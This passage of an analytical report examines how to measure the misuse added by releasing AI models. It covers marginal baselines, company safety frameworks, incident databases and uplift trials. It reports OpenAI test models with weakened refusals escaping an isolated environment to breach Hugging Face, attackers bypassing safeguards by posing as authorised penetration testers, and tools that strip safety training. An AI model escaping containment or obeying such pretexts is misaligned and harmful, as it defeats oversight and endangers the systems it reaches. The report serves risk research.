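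These shares are useful for dividing a bill, but they do not predict what a decision would change. A developer with a share of 3.3 points would have prevented no harm by withholding only its own model. The shares also depend on how many developers or releases the analyst counts. If a fourth developer publishes an equivalent model, the other three shares fall from 3.3 points to 2.5, although nobody is safer. If one of the original three instead publishes two equivalent versions, its total rises to 5 points when the analyst counts releases but stays at 3.3 when the analyst counts developers.

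The method also includes orders that could never happen, such as one in which DeepSeek's modified Llama comes out before Llama. An analyst could exclude those, but would still need to estimate the harm from every possible combination of releases. Five releases have 32 combinations and twenty have more than a million. Only one combination has occurred, so most of the estimates would be guesses. The Shapley value is therefore better for showing why the simple counts disagree than for assigning blame in a real case.

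### Bringing a harm forward

If a rival would have published an equivalent model later, the release only made the ability available sooner. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, the new model raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, and a rival would have matched it five months later. The release then adds 20 successful attacks a month for five months, or 100 in all.

Whether those 100 attacks are extra harm or earlier harm depends on the targets. If attackers keep finding new victims, 100 people suffer who otherwise would not have. If attackers would have worked through a fixed set of weak networks anyway, the same victims lose the same data a few months earlier, which is less serious.

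A delay of a few months matters most when defenders use it. Suppose 10,000 servers have a flaw that attackers can exploit only with a model of this quality. If owners fix 20 percent of the remaining servers each month, about 3,300 are still exposed after five months, so the delay protects two thirds of them. If owners fix 5 percent a month, about 7,700 are still exposed. If nobody fixes anything, the delay protects no server permanently. A delay also matters when the harm has a deadline, because a model released after an election cannot affect the vote.

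The capability lag is a rough estimate of how much sooner a leak of a closed model's weights makes its capabilities available, which is about half a year for hacking. Lambert may therefore be right to call such a leak an acceleration, but that is not reassuring if half a year is a large part of the time defenders need.

A release can make rival models arrive sooner. Their developers may study it, train on its output or hurry their own releases, so an analyst who uses the rivals' actual release dates as the baseline will underestimate how much later the same abilities would have arrived without it. Small accelerations also add up. If each of five developers in turn brings the next level of ability forward by two months, the fifth level arrives ten months early.

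### Marginal tests in law

The US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied a marginal test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It separated the risks and benefits specific to open weights from those of AI in general. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights and recommended monitoring instead.

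Monitoring makes sense because the finding can quickly become outdated. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the report, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature chose a different baseline in Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties. Its definition of these harms excluded those caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than the large models the bill covered. A developer could therefore have cited a textbook or a website as an alternative source, but not a rival's large model. If all five developers in the example had made such models, the fifth could not have reduced its 10 points to 2 by citing the fourth's model.

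Public information can be a poor baseline because, as Gopal and colleagues noted, a model can also tutor its user. Even if all the facts are public, the labour needed to plan an attack and correct mistakes may be scarce.

California's later law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps a version of this exclusion. The exclusion applies only if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broad general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot cite even a smaller open-weight model as the alternative source.

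### Marginal tests in company policy

Companies have generally allowed more comparison with rivals. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred at least implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft explicitly counted available open-weight models among the existing tools. Amazon counted publicly available research and tools such as internet search, a category that may or may not include other models.

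Meta's February 2025 framework came closest to a strict but-for test. A model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In the example with three equivalent models, none would reach the threshold, however dangerous they were.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. Such confirmation is difficult when the other developer's model is closed, but easier when the weights are published, because OpenAI can then test the model itself.

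This version was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI applied it to Astra. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that the company was preparing another version. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's obligations under European law and operates alongside the older one.

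Anthropic has changed its rules more. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency, but an October 2024 revision broadened this exception. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the new version narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would delay a dangerous model. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

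The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allows marginal arguments but makes them harder to hide. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. When the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

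One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline. The threshold concerns whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so a rival's release in 2026 does not change the baseline.

OpenAI used a post-AI baseline when it decided to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks, then compared it with closed models and three open-weight ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3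 Thinking. They found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

The researchers did not give the three open-weight rivals the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, since a determined attacker could train the rivals too. On the other hand, the baseline was very recent. Moonshot had published Kimi K2 less than four weeks before gpt-oss came out, so the test could show that gpt-oss added little to the open-weight models already available, but not how much such models had improved over the previous two years.

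### The case against marginal tests

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before. Published weights stay in circulation, so each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that, as baselines shift, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

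*Marginal risk is BS* argues more bluntly that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. The essay also points out that developers can pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps while keeping the same overall pace. Ten releases of 1 point each would do as much as five of 2 points, but each would look half as serious. The essay also claims that one of N developers should contribute roughly an Nth of the risk. This does not hold when the harm is overdetermined, as the author conceded after the comment about three developers.

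The usual reply is that, without a baseline, people can blame any tool a criminal used. Fraudsters use email, hackers use programming languages, and the participants in Gopal's experiment could use a search engine. Counting every crime involving these tools would make them all look dangerous without showing which restrictions would prevent any of those crimes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies.

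The reply justifies using a baseline but not moving it with every release. In the five-step example, someone investigating a particular attack needs to know that the fifth model added 2 points, because the attacker would otherwise have had the fourth. A government deciding whether AI has made hacking too easy needs to know that the chance of success has risen 10 points since web search, and to attribute that rise to all five releases together. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers clarify which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. No developer can do the second part alone, since attackers would still have a 9 percent chance of success if the fifth developer withheld its model.

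## Harms that leave no record of the model used

Under-attribution, the opposite of false blame, occurs when a release contributes to a harm but nobody connects the two. This usually happens because the person who used the model left no record that anyone else could find. Missed cases don't produce headlines that readers can check, as false blame does, so an analyst has to estimate how many there might be from what is known about who could have seen them.

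### Who can see misuse

The company behind a closed model can search its logs for abuse, close accounts and publish reports, but a model run on a private computer leaves no such logs. Misuse of closed models is therefore over-represented in public evidence. Tse and colleagues acknowledge in their November 2026 framework that developers can no longer monitor a model once its weights are released. Z.AI co-wrote the framework and publishes weights itself, so it had little to gain from saying this.

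The framework suggests that developers use indirect methods, such as inferring how people use downloaded models from the abuse of comparable closed ones, or monitoring the derivatives that people publish. Tse and colleagues accept that these methods do not fully make up for the missing records. The first method also assumes that people who run a model privately behave like people who let a company log their requests. That is doubtful, because people with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid being logged.

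Company reports of misuse are also biased. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much each company invests in detection, and include harms that the company prevented. A company that hires more investigators may report more misuse even in a year when misuse fell. Companies can also count a banned account as a case when there was no victim, whereas misuse of a privately run model often comes to light only after an attack.

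Publishing weights is only part of the reason for the missing records. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) points out that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. DeepSeek runs a hosted service and could keep logs much as OpenAI does. The Zhuhai hacker used that service, but investigators learned this only from his exposed files. Cases like his would stay hidden even if DeepSeek stopped publishing weights.

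Lee also describes an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised penetration test. This doesn't help identify the model, because hackers have used much the same pretext with Claude Code, which runs on a closed model.

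### What incident databases record

People who want to compare open and closed models often turn to public databases of AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three best-known databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports, and the rest came from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and a similar collection, AIAAIC. All three depend heavily on what journalists find out.

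AI incident databases have not always had a field for recording the model. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that AIAAIC had a field for the system's name but AIID did not. By March 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed "implicated system" among AIID's fields. But the system's name may not identify the model. A record that lists "WormGPT" could refer to a product built on GPT-J, Mixtral or Grok.

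Activity logs would often show which model was used, but according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), incident databases do not collect them. Official reporting schemes may not provide this evidence either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that the schemes cover different technical details, partly because people disagree about whether a report should explain an incident's cause or only flag it for investigation.

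Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that both the developer and the deployer (the organisation or person using the system) were unknown in 9.4 percent of 962 AIID incidents, or about 90. Four fifths of those involved deepfakes, including a phone scam in which a caller imitated a Canadian couple's son. The share with no identified model must be higher, because some records name a deployer but no developer, and others name a developer but not the model.

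Other records contain a guess about who provided and deployed the system. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 infer this from each incident's record and news articles. A second Claude model checked a sample and closely agreed about the providers, with an agreement score of 0.86 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the articles were read consistently, but not that the journalists had named the right company, since both models would repeat the same mistake.

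The study's coding rules also leave out much of the information needed to assess claims about open weights. Someone who uses AI privately does not count as a deployer, and the main analysis does not link an incident to the maker of an underlying general-purpose model. These choices are reasonable for a study of what companies tell their investors, but a scam that someone wrote at home with Llama could enter the data without any link to Meta.

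Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) handle missing information better in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents. They mark a field as missing when the source does not establish the answer. When they were unsure whether an agent had acted on its own, they calculated their results with all the doubtful records assigned one way, then all the other way. The share of agent-caused events with real harm ranged from 27 to 42 percent.

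When some cases of misuse have no identified model, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share that involved open-weight models. Suppose a database holds 100 cases, of which 40 involved closed models, 10 involved open-weight models and 50 have no identified model. An analyst who drops the 50 will report that open-weight models account for 20 percent of cases. The true figure could be anywhere from 10 percent, if all 50 involved closed models, to 60 percent, if all 50 involved open-weight models.

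### Correcting a count for missed cases

Those limits cover only the cases that someone recorded. If $n$ cases are on record and each real case had a probability $p$ of getting there with its model correctly identified, the number of real cases is roughly

$$N = \frac{n}{p}$$

Suppose that 50 percent of closed-model misuse is recorded but only 5 percent of open-model misuse is. If the record contains 40 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases, the real totals are about 80 and 200. Open models would then account for 71 percent of real misuse (200 of 280 cases) but only 20 percent of the identified cases on record.

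Both detection rates are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them. The table keeps the closed rate at 50 percent and varies the other:

| Assumed detection of open-model misuse | Real open cases | Real closed cases | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 25% | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 12.5% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 5% | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 80 | 93% |

With these counts, the open share depends only on the ratio between the two recording rates. If the rates were 5 percent for closed cases and 0.5 percent for open ones, there would be 2,800 real cases instead of 280, but the open share would still be 71 percent. Open-weight models account for most misuse whenever a closed case is more than four times as likely to be recorded as an open one. Chance also matters because only ten open cases were recorded. Even if their 5 percent recording rate were exactly right, the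 true number of open cases could plausibly be between about 100 and 360.

Open-model misuse could instead be more likely to be recorded than closed-model misuse. Malware that calls a model has to contain the model's name or address, which is how investigators identified the open-weight models behind LameHug and PromptLock. News coverage can have a similar effect. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and warned that sensational subjects such as deepfake impersonations may be over-reported. If open-model misuse were twice as likely as closed-model misuse to be recorded, the open share in the example would fall to 11 percent.

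Measuring the real rates of harm requires an independent count, which may not exist. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database but had no outside figure to check them against, because deepfake makers are often anonymous and no regulator counts the incidents.

The overlap between sources doesn't show how many events all of them missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. This works if every fish has a similar chance of being caught each time. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, but they warn that the duplicates don't show how many events were never found, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. Someone who runs a model at home and tells nobody has almost no chance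 of appearing in any of those sources.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that a database count is a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm. A lower limit can show that a problem exists, but it doesn't help compare open and closed models, because knowing that there were at least 40 cases involving one and at least 10 involving the other does not show which is more common.

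Correcting for detection also does not show how many cases would have happened without the release. Suppose that 15 percent of the open-model cases would not have. If there were really 200 cases, the release added about 30. An analyst who corrects only for detection would attribute all 200 to the release. One who instead applies the 15 percent to only the ten cases on record would attribute one or two to it and miss most of the 30.

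### When a lack of reports counts as evidence

People who defend a release often point out that nobody has found any harm from it. How much this is worth depends on the chance that someone would have found the harm if it had occurred. Let $h$ be the probability of harm before looking at the reports, and $d$ the probability that a real harm would have been reported. If there are no false reports, the probability of harm given that there are no reports is

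$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}$$

If a harm seemed 50 percent likely and $d$, the chance that it would be reported if it occurred, is 95 percent, a lack of reports reduces the probability of the harm to about 5 percent. If $d$ is 5 percent, the probability falls only to about 49 percent.

If an attack shut down a country's hospitals or payment systems, thousands of people would notice within hours, so if nobody has reported such an outage since a model's release, it almost certainly hasn't happened. Quiet fraud is harder to detect and to trace to a model, because some victims never realise they were cheated, others are too embarrassed to report it, and those who do report it rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

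Investigators may not identify the model involved in a harm, even when the harm is very visible. The lack of any mass outage is good evidence that no model has caused one. But if an outage occurs and investigators never name the model, that is poor evidence that a particular open-weight model was not involved, as the attack on Taiwan's government illustrates.

A lack of reports can still be evidence against a large amount of hidden harm. If each fraud has a 5 percent chance of being reported and linked to the model, independently of the others, there is a 60 percent chance that none of 10 frauds will be linked to it. For 100 frauds, the chance is 0.6 percent. Finding no cases would therefore be strong evidence against hundreds of frauds but little evidence against ten. The calculation fails if one careful group committed all 100, because investigators would then probably find either many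 of them or none.

Reports also take time to appear. Bloomberg's August 2026 story about Chinese hackers relied partly on screenshots from February, so a lack of reports one month after a release is weak evidence that no harm occurred. The dispute over the missing harm after the release of GLM-5.3 depends on what kind of harm people expected, who was looking for it, and for how long.

### Downloads and modified models

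When direct evidence of harm is scarce, people sometimes count models instead. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. Their makers had tagged them as "uncensored", "heretic" or "abliterated". Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, and Heretic is a program that removes a model's safety training.

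Other counts differ because they measure different things. In May, the American public radio station WYSU (2026) carried a report of over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Lin, Li and colleagues had counted 11,598 uncensored models in 2025. An analyst who put these figures in date order could wrongly conclude that the number had nearly halved between 2025 and 2026.

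None of these figures measures harm. New versions have become easier to make, so one enthusiast can publish dozens of them, and a tenfold rise in versions since 2024 does not mean there are ten times as many criminals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study based on 8,608 model repositories, also tested how selected models answered unsafe requests. The results are evidence of how the models respond to such requests, but they don't show who makes them.

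Download counts come closer to measuring use, but they are still a poor measure of harm. According to the law firm Akerman, the creator of one tool for removing safeguards reports that people have used it to make over 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. If one download in 10,000 led to a crime, there would be 1,300 crimes, but at a rate of one in ten million there would probably be only one or two. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Download counts are a poor guide even to the number of users or the amount of use, because one person may download the same model many times, while a single copy can serve a whole criminal group or write a million messages.

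Some people also have legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Stokel-Walker quotes Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, as saying that removing the safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann has an interest in defending the tool, but security researchers do need to ask questions that look malicious.

The counts are much better evidence about access. They show that compliant models are easy to find and that taking down a single copy achieves little. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but another version by the same maker, also without safeguards, was still available there in November. This evidence supports the premise that a criminal could have obtained such a model, but it doesn't establish whether any particular criminal did.

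### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on, and wrote that it could have been a hosted model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

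Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse and was testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that managed downloads for the test and used it to reach the internet.

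For those five days, anyone entering the incident in a database would have had to leave the model field empty or guess. An open-weight model might have seemed a reasonable guess, since safeguards were plainly not holding the attacker back, but it would have been wrong. The model became known because OpenAI's security team had noticed the activity and the company then disclosed it. If a criminal had run the same attack with downloaded weights, no developer could have come forward. The attack on Taiwan's government took place the same month, and by late September Lee still could not name a model for it.

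The defenders used an open-weight model. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the days it says such work would usually take. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Shen (2026) reported this in the South China Morning Post under the headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. The headline's claim that the model contained the hack goes further than Hugging Face's disclosure, which credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack.

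The incident is good evidence that a model can cause harm even when its developer keeps the weights private. It cannot show how much misuse results from publishing weights, because nobody had published the weights of the models that attacked. A closed attacker and an open defender are therefore not enough to conclude that publishing weights is safe. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, came close to that conclusion in OpenAI's announcement, saying that AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively", but he is not neutral, since Hugging Face's business is hosting open models.

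The benefit of GLM-5.2 should be measured against a baseline, just as a harm would be. Without it, Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek's V4-Pro or an older open-weight model, though these might have taken longer or missed more. It might also have asked for special access to a closed model, which OpenAI gave it after the incident. So the release probably helped, but by less than the full difference between hours and days.

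GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders because they could run it privately and give it attack code without being refused. An attacker would value the same things. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A single case in which a defender benefited can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights overall, particularly since defenders have much more reason than attackers to publicize their successes.

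## Evidence that would show a release added to misuse

An uplift trial is the most direct way to measure what a release adds, because researchers choose at random who gets the new model and any other difference between the groups is due to chance. When a trial isn't possible, researchers can look for events that resemble one, and investigators can examine a single case for signs that the offender needed the model.

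The label "uplift" can hide differences between studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because the label doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity researchers are estimating, or the direction of the effect.

### The groups a trial needs

A trial about a release needs at least four groups, each with one more tool than the last:

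1. Web search only.
2. Web search and a closed model with its safeguards on.
3. Both of these and the best earlier open-weight model.
4. All of these and the new open-weight model.

The marginal uplift of the release is the success rate with all available tools minus the success rate with all of them except the new model. Comparing the new model with web search alone would also credit it with what earlier models can do.

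The closed model needs its own group because its safeguards stop only some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models themselves, so participants should get versions of both open-weight models with the safeguards already removed.

Researchers can compare an old open-weight model with a new one through the same interface, so that participants don't know which one they have. Most trials can't do this because they compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, and those without one know it and may try less hard.

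It is harder to stop people from using other tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in the comparison group can use commercial AI "after hours", especially if the researchers pay bonuses for good results. This would make the tested model look less useful than it is.

### Trials so far

Most published trials concern biological weapons. Two of the best-known early ones came out in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial by RAND, an American research institute, in which teams planned an attack on paper. According to Walsh (2024), 15 teams of three took part, all with internet access. For each of four scenarios, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. RAND did not name either chatbot.

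The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, and RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack. Walsh thinks this may overstate the results, because the teams only wrote plans. Another serious problem is that a comparison among 15 teams can detect only a very large effect.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, but according to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy.

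The experts may have gained more than the students because of the model they used rather than their expertise. They had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

By July 2025, developers had published few trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people, and none for the six other companies it covers, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (Z.AI), which all publish weights. OpenAI is also among the six despite its 2024 trial, so the table probably covers only recent models.

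Later trials also tested practical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that compared using an AI model with using the internet alone. Some problems came from an unpolished voice and video interface, so the pilot partly tested the software around the model. The paper argues that researchers should record in detail how people use an AI system, as well as whether they succeed.

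*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of basic tasks. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of those 77 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6 percent).

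The people with models did get further through most of the intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work at a computer. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. However, the trial had just 57 participants, and ten of them did most of the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without the models. These ten also chose their own tasks from a list, which is a weaker design than fully random assignment.

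Hong and Zhang used models of roughly the same generation. Their results are compatible because answering a difficult question and carrying out a procedure require different skills. An analyst who quotes only one result could make these models look either very dangerous or nearly useless to a novice.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write attack plans with an unreleased model or a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tools the participants had used.

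The researchers set the threshold for material uplift beforehand. An improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise one. Only the radiological plans met this test, although the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields. The result shows why ability and uplift need separate tests. The rule was strict, though, since a model that greatly improved new plans but not revisions would have failed it.

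Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the new version no longer met the threshold. That result is reassuring for a hosted service but would be much less so for an open release, because users could try to remove both protections.

Anthropic came closer to measuring what a new model adds to an earlier one. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that accompanies the model, described a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol. The 12 who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. But participants who used Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 in a previous trial, where they had four days instead of three. With groups this small, differences in people and conditions can easily be mistaken for differences between models.

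| Trial | Participants | AI tools | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Two unnamed chatbots | Internet |
| OpenAI | 100 experts and students | GPT-4, without refusals for experts | Internet |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Closed models from three companies, filters off | Internet |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models at once, mainly closed | Internet |
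| Anthropic | 28 biologists | Mythos Preview, without refusals | Internet, and Opus 4.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One unreleased model | Internet |

None of these trials isolates the effect of an open release, because none compares a new open-weight model with the best earlier one. Gopal's experiment used open-weight models but had no comparison group.

OpenAI used automated tests, not human participants, to compare gpt-oss with other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one biology test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. A trial that compared gpt-oss only with web search might have found that it helped people a great deal, even though DeepSeek or Kimi would have helped them about as much.

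### How many people a trial needs

The necessary size depends mainly on how small a difference the trial has to detect. If the success rates in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

At the usual 5 percent significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that really exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. To detect a rise in success from 5 to 10 percent, a trial therefore needs

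$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0475+0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 431$$

people per group, or a little over 1,700 for four groups. If the researchers want to test three comparisons and correct for it, they need about 575 per group.

The most important comparison for a release is with the best earlier open-weight model, and it is often the hardest to make. In the earlier example of an amateur hacker, the chance of success was 1 percent with web search, 9 percent with the best earlier open-weight model and 11 percent with the new one. Detecting the rise from 1 to 11 percent takes roughly 85 people per group, while detecting the rise from 9 to 11 percent takes about 3,500. A trial can therefore be big enough to show that AI helps hackers but about forty times too small to show that the new model helps them more than the earlier one did.

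Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, according to a report by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The report's author helped run the trial. At the same cost per person, a trial with four groups of 430 would cost about $21 million. The total would probably be lower, since the report describes most of the costs as fixed and adding another model as straightforward, though each added comparison would still need another group of people.

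Researchers can save some of this expense by measuring progress as well as final success. In a simulated network attack, for instance, they can count the steps each person completes. This makes small effects easier to detect, but a hacker who completes 20 of 32 steps may still steal nothing.

### What a null result means

A null result means the difference between the groups is too small to rule out chance. People often mistake it for proof that there is no difference.

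Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had planned for, and they write that this left their trial underpowered. By the formula above, a trial with about 76 people per group has only a 22 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent.

Based on the nine successes in the trial, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the models' effect runs from −10 to +7 percentage points. That is good evidence against the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain that a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted, but weak evidence against a gain of 5 points.

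Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to double the success rate from 5 to 10 percent or to have no effect. A null result from a trial with 22 percent power should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 45 percent. With 80 percent power, the same result would lower it to about 17 percent.

OpenAI's researchers argued in 2024 that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, but that in a test meant to warn of danger, missing a real effect may do much more harm. This is especially true for published weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

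METR's proposal calls for large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. If a trial found a problem, developers would tighten their safeguards. The proposal explicitly assumes that developers can reverse a release to a meaningful degree, so it suits closed models much better than open ones. A developer of open-weight models could instead offer a hosted service first and run the trial before publishing the weights. It would have to wait for the trial to finish, and Hong's trial alone lasted eight weeks, during which four leading models came out.

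A null result also becomes outdated as models improve. Hong's participants used models from mid-2025. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the newer model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic described this assessment as cautious and based it largely on expert judgement and automated tests. The assessment is therefore a reason to repeat the trial with current models, but it cannot replace a new trial.

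### Natural experiments

Trials measure what volunteers can do when asked, not how many people commit crimes, which also depends on motives, money and the police. To measure that, researchers have to compare real harms, and the usual difficulty is finding a good substitute for a trial's control group, the people who did not get the model.

One method is difference-in-differences, which compares a harm that the model can assist with one that it cannot. Suppose that police record an average of 1,000 message scams and 500 cheque frauds a month in the year before a release, and 1,400 and 600 in the year after. A language model can write messages but is of little use for forging a cheque, so cheque fraud gives an idea of how fraud would have changed anyway. The estimated effect on message scams is

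$$(1{,}400-1{,}000)-(600-500)=300 \text{ a month}$$

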